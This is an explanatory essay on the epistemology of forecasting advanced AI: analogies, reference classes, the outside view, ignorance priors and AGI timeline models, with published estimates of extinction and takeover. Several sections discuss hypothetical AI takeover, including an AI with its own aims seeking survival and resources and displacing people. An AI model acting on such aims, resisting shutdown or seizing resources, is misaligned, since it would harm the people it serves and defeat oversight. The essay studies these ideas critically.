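# Reasoning about advanced AI without historical precedents

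## What is set aside when every precedent is rejected

Advanced AI loosely means artificial intelligence that would match or outdo people at most intellectual work. No such system has a track record yet, so people who argue about its effects usually start from a precedent, a past case they use as a guide to what AI will do. Writers have pointed to how humans wiped out many other species, how nuclear weapons set off an arms race, and how the Industrial Revolution sped up economic growth.

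*Analysis of key AI analogies* reviews seven popular comparisons, ranging from aliens to nuclear fission, and concludes that no precedent closely matches AI across the fifty or more features that matter for governing it. The review warns against relying on any single comparison. If all of them were worthless as evidence, much of the public argument about AI, both hopeful and fearful, would disappear, and any claims people still wanted to make would need a different kind of support.

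### Analogies, reference classes and the two views

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out an argument from analogy in three steps. A familiar case, the source, is known to be like the case in question, the target, in some ways. The source is also known to have another feature. So the target has that feature too, or a similar one. A well-known argument about AI takes humans and gorillas as the source. Humans are cleverer than gorillas, and the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, so the argument concludes that if machines become cleverer than humans, the fate of humans will depend on machines.

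The fact that computers are not apes does not undermine this argument. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as requiring the same system of relations to hold in both cases, whether or not the things related look alike. Here, the relation between a cleverer party and a less clever one must hold in both cases. Even then, the conclusion does not follow with certainty, and philosophers disagree about what makes some analogies stronger than others.

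A reference class is a set of past cases, and the frequency of an outcome among them is used as the probability of that outcome in a new case. For example, one could list every invention that people once feared would end humanity, calculate the fraction that did, and use it as the chance that AI will. But AI is also a software product, a possible weapon and perhaps a new kind of competitor to humans, and each description puts it in a different class with a different frequency. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that some version of it affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that do not define probability as frequency.

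Forecasting from a reference class is called taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. If a company promises to build human-level AI in three years, an outside-view forecaster asks how often such promises have come true on time, while an inside-view forecaster looks at the company's chips, data and algorithms.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed the inside view for much overoptimism in planning. The usual example, from Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'*, is a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on decision making. The members' private estimates of the time to a finished draft clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that none of the others had taken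 less than seven years. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke and defends the outside view on general grounds, provided that the reference class is "properly chosen". Choosing a reference class is easy for textbooks, but for AI most of the disagreement is about which class to choose.

### What precedents have supplied

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued against most analogies about AI risk, and began with examples from well-known people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had said that building superior AI was sort of like inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had likened AI to nuclear weapons, because everybody loses in a nuclear war and everybody would lose if AI took over. Barnett thought such comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems behave,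 but give audiences the impression of a specific and credible model.

Barnett also objected that such comparisons are chosen selectively. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but tear its keeper's face off as an adult. Barnett asked why the comparison was to a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a creature raised with care can turn on the person who raised it, and so that a misaligned AI, one with aims its makers did not intend, is possible. It doesn't show how likely that is. Estimating the likelihood would require a reason to think AI is more like the chimpanzee than the dog, and the estimate would then rest on that reason rather than on the comparison.

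Barnett did not want to ban analogies. They can explain a new idea or convey a picture. They can also serve as members of a reference class, but there they count for little until someone has searched for all the relevant cases, whether or not they support the argument. Analogies are hard to avoid. Barnett's own sketch of the future had AIs "born directly into our society" to fill human-shaped roles, and a reader objected that it drew its reassurance from the way children grow up. Barnett replied that the sketch was meant to be evocative and was not an argument. The same complaint appears in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers parables where a reader would expect evidence.

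Freitas-Groff had already done roughly the kind of search Barnett asked for. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) gathered six reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in all areas. It used them to estimate the chance that AGI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control. The six classes gave the following ranges for the first fifty years.

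| Reference class | Human extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 to 67% | near 0 to 50% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.056% | no estimate |
| Governments and corporations | no estimate | 4.7% to 50% |
| Earlier inventions | 0.61% to 6.33% | 1.25% to 17.8% |
| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.104% | 34.3% to 69.3% |
| Defective products | near 0 to 58.5% | no estimate |

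Several entries are stand-ins. The figure for defective products is the share with a serious defect, and the control figure for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms society, which Freitas-Groff concedes is different from a share of resources. Across the classes, estimates range from 5% to 60% for AGI control over current human resources, and from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070.

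A calculation in the first row shows how much the extinction rate depends on which species are counted as intelligent. About half of all species of megafauna, the very large animals, died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only "newly intelligent species", the rate is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff could tell, none of them caused any extinctions. Dividing the same 50% by the eight living species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing it by some 450 species of primate gives 0.11%.

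Freitas-Groff knew the objection but did not think it made the exercise useless. Some reference classes are more plausible than others, the spread of answers is itself informative, and the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. To be very worried, for example, one has to give weight to what humans did to other animals. Freitas-Groff offered the results as a starting point for adjustment and warned that every stage had involved judgment calls.

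Rejecting every precedent means setting aside all of this, including both the 67% and the 0.056%. It also means giving up past cases as a way to help make a danger believable. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay, pairs thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong with episodes in which a similar pattern has already done serious harm. Its stated reason is that claims about something that has never existed are easy to dismiss as fearmongering.

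### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the outside view

The longest-running argument over whether past cases can guide expectations about AI began in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Outside View of Singularity*, the short post by Hanson that opened it, treated the arrival of machine intelligence as the next in a series of jumps in growth. Growth on Earth had been steady for long stretches and had jumped to a faster rate perhaps four times, with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. By Hanson's figures, the human population doubled every 230,000 years when people hunted and every 860 years when they farmed, while the industrial economy came to double about every 15 years. Hanson took the pattern to suggest that another jump was perhaps overdue, and that the economy would then take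 between a week and a month to double.

Hanson also noted that whoever started each new mode of growth in the series had gained an advantage, but that this advantage seemed to shrink each time. Britain, for example, began the Industrial Revolution but ended up not far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected the next jump to produce only moderate inequality, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

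Yudkowsky thought the series was the wrong thing to look at. In the exchange that followed, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he granted that the outside view wins where many similar cases come from the same kind of cause, as with textbooks. Where the causes themselves change, past totals are no longer a reliable guide. For example, human engineers thinking at human speed produced Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. If machines that think a million times faster take over the engineering, the old rate can't be used to predict the new one, though one can still say that progress ought to speed up. Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning the weak inside view. It involves picturing the causal process and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors one side.

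The choice of reference class also depends on who makes it. Three years earlier, in the mailing-list post *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky had warned that people who look for relevant instances will remember the ones that suit their thesis. By 2010, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he was calling the result "reference class tennis". One blogger had grouped the idea of an AI-driven upheaval with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have allegedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky could as easily have grouped it with the origin of life, and would then have concluded that anyone who expected business as usual would look foolish. Each of them can call their choice obvious, and only the event itself would show who had chosen well.

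Hanson replied that talking about causes doesn't avoid this, because any reasoning about a new thing keeps some of its features and ignores the rest. Comparing a hammer with a mask because they have similar texture and color is silly if the question is how hard the hammer is to carry, but sensible if the question is whether it would look good on a wall. The chosen features should suit the purpose and have proved useful elsewhere. Hanson's came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, while Yudkowsky's were largely Yudkowsky's own. Hanson did not treat the series as a law, and put the chance that it would fail to continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. The two still disagreed widely about the chance that a single AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and estimated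 that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

A person who rejects every precedent has to side with Yudkowsky against the series of growth jumps, but it is less clear that they can keep his alternative. In Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, the critic of the outside view points to the engineers who landed a spacecraft on the Moon with no earlier Moon landing to go by. The defender answers that those engineers assumed each screw would behave as screws always had. The critic agrees, and adds that nobody claims to build an inside view out of nothing. So a forecast made without similar whole cases can still depend on how the parts behaved in the past. A person who rejects precedents therefore needs to say whether they reject only the whole cases or also the past behavior of the parts.

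### Three strengths of rejection

Weak rejection discards cases from outside AI, including apes, steam engines, the nuclear arms race and the growth jumps. It also discards five of Freitas-Groff's six classes, leaving only AI systems to date, the class with the highest minimum for control of resources and one of the lowest maximums for extinction. It keeps experiments on current models, records of how AI systems have improved, physical laws and mathematics. It also keeps direct knowledge of the companies that build AI, although nobody may cite an old arms race to show how those companies will act.

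Middle rejection also discards earlier AI systems as precedents. It suits someone who thinks that advanced AI will differ in kind from today's chatbots. On this view, we can't infer anything about the system in question from what an existing model did in a test or how fast earlier models improved. We can still use physics, mathematics, present facts about people, companies and factories, and anything we can deduce from a description of the future system.

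Strong rejection of precedents discards every past regularity, including physical laws. People learned that chips need electricity from past chips, so that is discarded too. Logic, mathematics and definitions remain, as do conclusions of the form "if a system is like this, then that follows". But no observation can show that the "if" will be true of anything tomorrow, which raises David Hume's problem of why the past should be a guide to the future at all.

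Eight kinds of reasoning about advanced AI do not, on their face, cite a past case from outside AI:

- Ignorance priors give probabilities to a list of possibilities when nothing is known to favor any of them.
- Deductions about goal-seeking agents work out what would help an agent reach almost any goal, such as staying switched on.
- Incentive models write down the choices and payoffs that AI developers face and derive what each would do in its own interest.
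- Arguments from limits use physical, computational and economic constraints to bound what any AI could do, or how fast.
- Experiments put current AI systems into chosen situations and record their behavior.
- Trend extrapolation extends a quantity measured on successive AI systems, such as the length of the tasks they can complete.
- Forecasting models combine estimates of inputs such as computing power, spending and the pace of research into a date or a probability.
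- Worst-case design looks for a safeguard that is acceptable in every case on a stated list, without asking how probable each case is.

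## How to tell whether an argument contains a hidden analogy

An argument can depend on a past case without naming it. Someone may say that superior intelligence always ends up in control without mentioning gorillas, even though their only reason to believe it is what humans did to gorillas. Their claim is a bridging premise, a general claim that connects known facts to a conclusion about advanced AI. A bridging premise is a hidden analogy if its only support is resemblance to a past case. Any of the eight kinds of reasoning might contain one, so a person who rejects precedents has to check an argument's premises as well as its examples.

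### Taking the past case away

Aristotle described how an argument can draw a general claim from a past case and apply it to a new one. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs, the question is whether war between Athens and neighboring Thebes would be an evil. Thebes's war against its own neighbors, the Phocians, had been an evil for Thebes. The arguer concludes from this one war that making war on neighbors is an evil. A war between Athens and Thebes would be a war on neighbors, so it would be an evil too.

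Only the first step of the argument relies on the Phocian war. If every war on neighbors is an evil, and the new war is a war on neighbors, then the new war is an evil, whatever happened to Thebes. An Athenian could drop the Phocian example and keep the conclusion only if he had other grounds for the general claim, such as the cost of guarding a hostile border.

This suggests a removal test, which consists of deleting every past case from an argument and checking whether each premise still has support. If a premise loses all its support, it was a hidden analogy. The test identifies where support comes from but doesn't measure how much there is, so a premise that keeps some support may still be false.

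Some arguments have a well-supported general rule and still need the past case. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, Davies and Russell imagine that Bob and John each own a 1982 Ford Mustang with the same design, engine and condition. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but if John's is red, Bob's may be any color. The cars are equally alike in both inferences, so the amount of similarity can't explain why only the first is good. It is good because people know that make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine a car's value, though not its color. That rule doesn't tell them what the value is, so they still need to know what John's car is worth.

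Davies and Russell call this kind of knowledge a determination rule. It has the form *Q* = *F*(*P*₁, …, *P*ₘ), so any two things with the same values of *P*₁ to *P*ₘ also have the same value of *Q*. A person can know that such a function exists without knowing what it is. If Bob doesn't know how to work out the price of a Mustang, he can learn something from John's $3,500 that he couldn't learn from the rule. In the simplest version, either everything with *P* has *Q* or nothing with *P* has it. *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (Davies 1988) gives the example of a toll bridge where either every car leaving the city pays or none does, so watching one car is enough to find out which.

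If we apply the removal test to the used-car argument by taking out John's car, the argument still supports the rule but no longer supports the price. A person who rejects precedents could therefore know which factors decide an outcome without being able to predict it.

Determination rules are also hard to find. They require a list of every relevant factor, and the Encyclopedia notes that medical researchers who test drugs on animals have no such list. They run the tests partly to catch reactions that no theory predicted. A rule that determines when a new kind of intelligence displaces an old one would also need such a list, and establishing it would be at least as hard as justifying the comparison with gorillas.

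### Bartha and Norton on what makes an analogy good

Most analogies have neither an independent general claim nor a determination rule behind them. The philosopher Paul Bartha's articulation model sets two conditions for these analogies. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the features it shares with the target and the further feature being inferred. The second, potential for generalization, requires that there be no compelling reason to think the same kind of connection couldn't hold in the target.

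One of Bartha's examples comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To test this guess, Bartha would begin with the proof about rectangles. If the sides are *x* and *y*, a fixed perimeter means that *x* + *y* equals some constant *c*, so the area is *x*(*c* − *x*), which calculus shows is largest when *x* = *c*/2. The proof uses a formula for perimeter, a formula for area and a method for finding a maximum. Boxes have counterparts of all three, so the guess passes the test.

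An analogy passes the test only if some of the features that matter in the source are known to have counterparts in the target, and none are known to be missing there. Passing shows only that the idea is a serious possibility that deserves investigation, and doesn't establish how probable it is.

Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that each good analogy is strong because of a particular fact that is true of both systems, which Norton calls the fact of analogy. For example, Galileo reported in 1610 that bright points appeared on the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and later joined up with it. Mountain peaks on Earth catch the light before the plains do, so Galileo concluded that the Moon has mountains. The fact of analogy is that the moving dark patches on the Moon, like those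 on Earth, are shadows formed by straight rays of sunlight. Given that fact, geometry shows that the bright points are high ground, and their distance from the edge of the light gives their height, which Galileo put at about four miles for the tallest.

Galileo's argument barely depends on the comparison with the Earth. Norton remarks that Galileo could equally have thought of a person turning their head in a lamplit room, whose nose catches the light before the rest of the face. Without the Earth's mountains, Galileo could still have argued from how light behaves and what he observed on the Moon. The risky step was accepting that the patches were shadows, since something else might have produced the same pattern. Galileo even suggested that a layer of dense material surrounds the Moon, and then had to assume that it did not bend the light enough to create false peaks.

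Norton's second case shows how engineers test an analogy they rely on. Hot gas flowing through a pipe loses momentum to the walls through friction, and also loses heat to them. Osborne Reynolds, a nineteenth-century engineer, proposed that the two losses work in the same way. The modern form of his claim is the equation *f*/8 = *St*, where *f* measures friction and *St* measures heat transfer. The equation is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Engineers test it by measuring both, not by counting the ways in which heat resembles momentum. They have found that it fails for liquids and for smooth flow, and holds only roughly for gases in turbulent flow.

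Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, accepts this account of Galileo but objects that it fails where the common pattern is itself in doubt. Nineteenth-century physicists wanted to know why hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, as a tuning fork does with sound. Some guessed that atoms vibrate in a similar way, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of the light. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, since that was what they were trying to find out. Under Norton's theory, their reasoning would have no warrant, although many people at the time thought the idea plausible. Bartha concludes that a common pattern is often the goal of an analogy rather than what drives it.

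Norton (2020) agrees in *Author's Responses* that the physicists had no warrant, and thinks this is the right result. Quantum theory later showed that atoms do not behave like tuning forks, so the inference was a fallacy. Norton adds that his theory is about what justifies an inference, not how scientists arrive at one. A good inference can even rest on a fact that the scientist cannot state.

Bartha and Norton are partly answering different questions. Bartha wants to know which ideas deserve study before anyone knows the answer, and a comparison with tuning forks or gorillas may be good enough for that. Norton wants to know whether a conclusion has support. His standard is hard to apply to an open question, since nobody in 1871 could have checked the tuning-fork idea against quantum theory. But people can check whether they have any evidence for the common pattern besides the source case.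 For gorillas and AI, that is in dispute, so the comparison may justify research, but neither philosopher's account would turn it into a probability that AI takes control.

Where an idea came from is also separate from what supports it now. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds that might relieve spasms, and noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Researchers had seen only morphine do that, so Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also kill pain. Tests on animals and then on people confirmed it. A doctor who had never heard of morphine could now prescribe meperidine based on those tests. Similarly, someone who first worried about AI because of the gorilla analogy may since have found other reasons, so the removal test applies to the reasons they have today.

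### Four kinds of support

Support for a bridging premise can come from a proof or definition, a law tested across many cases, measurement of the system itself, or resemblance to a few cases.

A proof or definition doesn't rely on past cases. For example, a program that always picks the option it ranks highest never picks the one it ranks second, and this is true even if we reject every precedent.

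A tested law depends on past cases, but not on any particular one. Davies lists what makes such a generalization strong, including how many cases have confirmed it, how varied they were and whether anyone knows of a counterexample. A single case can't supply any of this. The law that energy is conserved has passed tests in so many different settings that it would be just as strong without the evidence from steam engines. Because the law applies directly to a data center, nobody has to argue that a data center resembles a steam engine.

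Galileo could measure the Moon itself, and engineers can measure the gas in pipes. Nobody can measure an advanced AI that does not exist yet. People can measure today's systems, but those results count as evidence about later systems only under weak rejection.

If a premise has none of the other three, it rests on resemblance to a few cases. The difference between a few cases and a tested law is one of degree. Hanson's series of growth jumps, for example, has about four members, all on one planet, so it is much closer to resemblance than to a law like the conservation of energy.

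A proof holds for whatever meets its assumptions, but it can't show that anything in the world meets them. Galileo's geometry was certain, but it gave the height of a lunar mountain only if the dark patches on the Moon were shadows. The same limit applies to theorems about an expected-utility maximizer, an agent that picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value by its own ranking of outcomes. The theorems are true of every such agent, but they don't show that any AI will be one. The claim that an AI will be one is a further bridging premise and needs its own support. A hidden analogy can easily slip in here, because a reader who has just checked a valid proof may not notice that the only reason for expecting a machine to have settled goals is that people seem to have them.

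### The species argument without species

One argument that AI smarter than people would displace them is that more intelligent species displaced less intelligent ones. Reconstructed in Aristotle's way, the argument rests on the general claim that whatever is more intelligent displaces whatever is less so. Without the examples of species, nothing in logic or physics supports that claim. Even with those examples, it is a weak law. The other great apes are more intelligent than most animals, but Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions they had caused, so intelligence alone does not seem to determine whether one species displaces another.

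A defender could restate the argument without mentioning species:

1. Advanced AI would plan better than people do.
2. It would have aims of its own, and people would stand in the way of some of them.
3. It would need some of the same limited things that people need, such as energy and land.
4. When the two came into conflict, the better planner would get its way.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since planning is part of the intellectual work that makes an AI count as advanced. The definition can't show that anyone will build such an AI.

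We can deduce part of the second premise. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for very many final goals, so an agent with almost any goal might come into conflict with people over them. But this applies only to an agent that has goals. Whether advanced AI would have goals depends on how people build and train it, and apes provide no evidence about that.

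A physical law supports the third premise, since energy used for one purpose is not available for another. But we can't infer from this law how much energy an AI would seek, or whether enough would be left for people.

The fourth premise is the weakest. It would be true by definition if "better planner" meant whoever wins a conflict, but then the first premise would lose its support, because advanced AI is defined in terms of intellectual work, not winning. In a game like chess, measurements support the fourth premise, since programs that are better at searching through moves beat people. Outside a game, the result also depends on who controls the factories, the weapons and the power supply, and at the start people control all of them. If someone is still sure that the better planner would win, and the only reason they can give is what clever humans did to other animals, the hidden analogy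 is in this premise.

Without the analogy, the argument supports only a conditional conclusion. If an advanced AI had aims that conflicted with those of people, and if better planning were enough to win such a conflict, then the AI could displace people. The original argument seemed to establish both conditions because humans had aims of their own and won.

Applying Bartha's standard means re-examining the second premise. People have some say in what an AI is trained to do, whereas other animals had no say in what humans wanted. If training reliably gave AI the aims its makers intended, AI would lack a feature that mattered in the human case, and the analogy would fail. If training is unreliable, the analogy could still meet the standard, but it would show only that displacement deserves investigation.

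### Is all thought analogy?

A more radical objection is that nobody can remove analogies from an argument because thinking is made of them. Hofstadter and Sander argue in *Surfaces and Essences* that every concept comes from a long series of analogies, most of them unconscious, and that people make sense of anything new by matching it to something familiar. Hofstadter's earlier essay, *Presidential Lectures*, describes a concept as a package of analogies and uses the word "shadow" as an example. Dry land behind a mountain range lies in a rain shadow, the bare patch under a tree after snowfall could be called a snow shadow, and a young swimmer whose mother competed in the Olympics may live in her mother's shadow. On this view, even saying that AI runs on computer chips draws on earlier experience of chips.

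This thesis, however, is about how people acquire concepts. Galileo presumably learned what a shadow is from trees and walls, but the height of the lunar mountains follows from straight rays and triangles, so someone who had learned the word another way would also get four miles. The same geometry can't give the height of the swimmer's mother, because that kind of shadow doesn't involve light rays.

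Hofstadter and Sander distinguish everyday concepts such as "chair" from specialized ones such as "prime number" and "DNA", whose members share something that people can state precisely. The proof that there is no largest prime uses only the definition of a prime and the rules of arithmetic, regardless of how its readers first learned to count. Hofstadter also objects to treating analogy as a special variety of reasoning, and concedes that his whole view may be "somewhat wrong". A critic in the New York Journal of Books called the claim of *Surfaces and Essences* shallow and "perhaps even a tautology". If every use of a word counts as an analogy, then the proof about primes and the argument about gorillas both rest on analogy, and we still need to explain why the proof is so much better.

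The thesis does matter for vague words. "Intelligence" and "goal" are more like "chair" than "prime number", and people learned them from humans and other animals. The premise that an intelligent system will have goals can seem true by definition to someone who has only met intelligent things that had them. Applying the removal test to this premise requires defining "intelligent" without pointing to a person or an ape, perhaps as a score on a stated set of tasks, and then asking whether anything about goals still follows.

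## What can be said from ignorance alone

If an argument about AI fails the removal test and nothing replaces the lost support, people may still want to know how probable its conclusion is. One old way to assign a probability is the principle of indifference: if we know nothing that favors any of several possibilities over the others, we should give them all the same probability. For example, a contestant who has no idea which of three doors hides a prize gives each door a probability of 1/3. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle, although he was critical of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes. A probability that someone holds before looking at the evidence is a prior, and one that comes from this principle is an ignorance prior.

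### Different lists give different answers

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, repeats an example from Keynes in which all we know about a man is that he comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. We therefore give each a probability of 1/3. But if we group Ireland and Great Britain together as the British Isles, there are only two options, and France gets a probability of 1/2.

The same thing happens with AI if we give every possibility equal probability. If the possibilities are that AI wipes out humanity and that it doesn't, extinction gets 1/2. If we split survival into a future where people stay in control and one where machines take over, extinction gets 1/3. If we then split extinction into three possible causes, it gets 3/5, even though we have learned nothing about AI.

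Using the most detailed list possible doesn't help, because many quantities have no most detailed list. The Encyclopedia describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If we spread the probability evenly over the possible lengths, the probability that a cube's side is no longer than half a foot is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of at most 1/4 of a square foot and a volume of at most 1/8 of a cubic foot, so spreading the probability evenly over the possible areas gives 1/4, and over the possible volumes 1/8.

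Norton uses a puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises to rule out the defense that one description is more natural than the others. A glass holds wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If we spread the probability evenly over that range, the chance that the glass holds more wine than water is 1/3. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and if we spread the probability evenly over that ratio instead, the chance is 2/3. The two descriptions differ only in swapping "wine" and "water", so neither can be more natural than the other.

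The principle works for the three doors because the rules of the game list the possibilities. With dice, Norton notes, physical symmetry is a more reliable guide than our ignorance. Nobody has a comparable list of possibilities for AI. Anyone who treats an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, or counts the ways its training could turn out, has the same problem.

### Laplace's rule and "no AGI yet"

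The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace extended the principle to repeated events. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. For AI, we can treat each year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or does not.

Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI, and that before any research we consider all values of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a given *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of *p* gives

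∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1).

By the same calculation, the probability of *n* + *k* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *k* + 1). Dividing this by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the probability that *k* more years will fail once *n* have failed, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). The probability of AGI within those *k* years is what remains:

*k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

For a single year, this is 1/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession for an unbroken run of failures.

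Researchers usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Counting from then gives 70 failures by 2026, so the probability of AGI within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. But we could also count from 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest and set off the current boom. That gives 14 failures and a probability of 10/25, or 40%. The probability more than triples only because the later start leaves out 56 failures.

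The length of a trial matters less. With monthly trials since 1956, there have been 840 failures and the next ten years contain 120 trials, so the probability of AGI in that time is 120/961, still about 12%. The choice matters much more at the beginning. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that yearly trials imply the researchers of 1956 had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years, and that monthly trials raise this to 99%.

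Spreading probability evenly over *p*, as Laplace's prior does, is only one way to represent ignorance. Statisticians also use the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and 1. From the 64 failures up to 2020, Davidson calculated a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 with Laplace's prior and about 11% with the Jeffreys prior.

### Davidson's attempt to discipline the inputs

Davidson wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His main objection to Laplace's rule is that it starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. That objection relies on precedents, so someone who rejects them would need another reason to call 50% too high, such as how little the computers of 1956 could do.

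Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, which stands for how hard AGI seemed before anyone tried to build it. In the simplest version, the probability of success within the next *k* trials, after *n* failures, becomes

*k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1).

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. A larger *N* lowers the forecast and makes it less sensitive to the start date, since a run of failures is less surprising to someone who expected AGI to be hard. The framework has four inputs.

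| Input | Davidson's choices | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1956, with some weight on 2000 | The start of AI research, or the time when computing power like a brain's became affordable |
| Trial | A year, 1% more total research, or 1% more computing power in the largest training run | Convention, economic studies of research, and AI's own records |
| First-trial probability | Between 1/1000 and 1/100 a year, with 1/300 as the central value | Four reference classes from outside AI |
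| Virtual successes, which set how fast failures lower the estimate | 0.5 to 1 | Judgment about what a reasonable update would be |

The first-trial probability comes almost entirely from other fields. Davidson gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a scientific field had seriously tried to build. Eleven successful examples had taken a median of 75 years, and a conservative estimate that allowed for the failures missing from this list was 1/300. Notable mathematical conjectures suggested about 1/170, but Davidson doubted that proving a conjecture resembles building AGI. Assuming there had been two inventions that transformed society, their rarity suggested an upper limit of 1/130. Davidson also reasoned that the method should not predict success for too many of the other transformative technologies that scientists were working on in 2020, which suggested a limit of 1/100. Davidson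 called all these arguments fairly weak.

The choice of trial also relied on data from other technologies. To count trials by the amount of research, Davidson compared the growth of AI research, about 11% a year, with the 4.3% average for American research as a whole between 1930 and 2014. Because AI research was growing faster than that average, each year contained more trials, which raised the forecast.

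When each year from 1956 counted as one trial, and the first trial had a 1/300 chance of success, the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 4%. Counting trials by research instead of years gave a central estimate of 8%, and counting them by computing power gave 15%. A weighted average, which included a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave 2036 estimates from 1% to 18%.

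These forecasts date from March 2021, when Davidson took GPT-3, a language model that cost around $4.6 million to train, as the largest training run so far. In the yearly version, six more years without AGI lower the chance of AGI in the next year only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI, so the calculation for 2026 would be the same if AI systems had not improved since 2020.

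A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the framework, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson had conceded that research isn't really a series of independent trials, but argued that the choice of inputs matters more than this assumption. In one test, he compared the framework with a model in which AGI required several steps in sequence. After a few decades, the two models' estimates for the next trial differed by less than a factor of two.

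That defense makes the inputs even more important, and weak rejection removes the support for the most important one, the first-trial probability. If we keep yearly trials from 1956 but vary that probability from 1/2 to 1/10,000, the 2021 forecast for AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to less than 0.2%. We can't determine the right value from AI's history, because it contains no success to show how hard AGI is.

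### Narayanan and Kapoor on the probability of extinction

The probability that AI will wipe out humanity is even harder to estimate. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no existing estimate justifies government action. They say that a government that limits what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster can offer a skeptic only three kinds of explanation.

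An inductive estimate comes from a reference class. Car insurers have good reference classes, and choosing a different set of drivers might change their estimate by 20% or so. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think these are no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

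A deductive estimate relies on a trusted model of how the world works. Although no large asteroid has struck in recorded history, scientists can estimate the danger because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable model connects AI research to human extinction.

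Forecasters must then rely on their own judgment. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38%.

A good forecasting record doesn't show who is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

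The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. The blogger titotal discusses a survey in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Members of the public gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, researchers first mentioned unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. At least one of these answers must be badly wrong, and the respondents had learned nothing new about AI.

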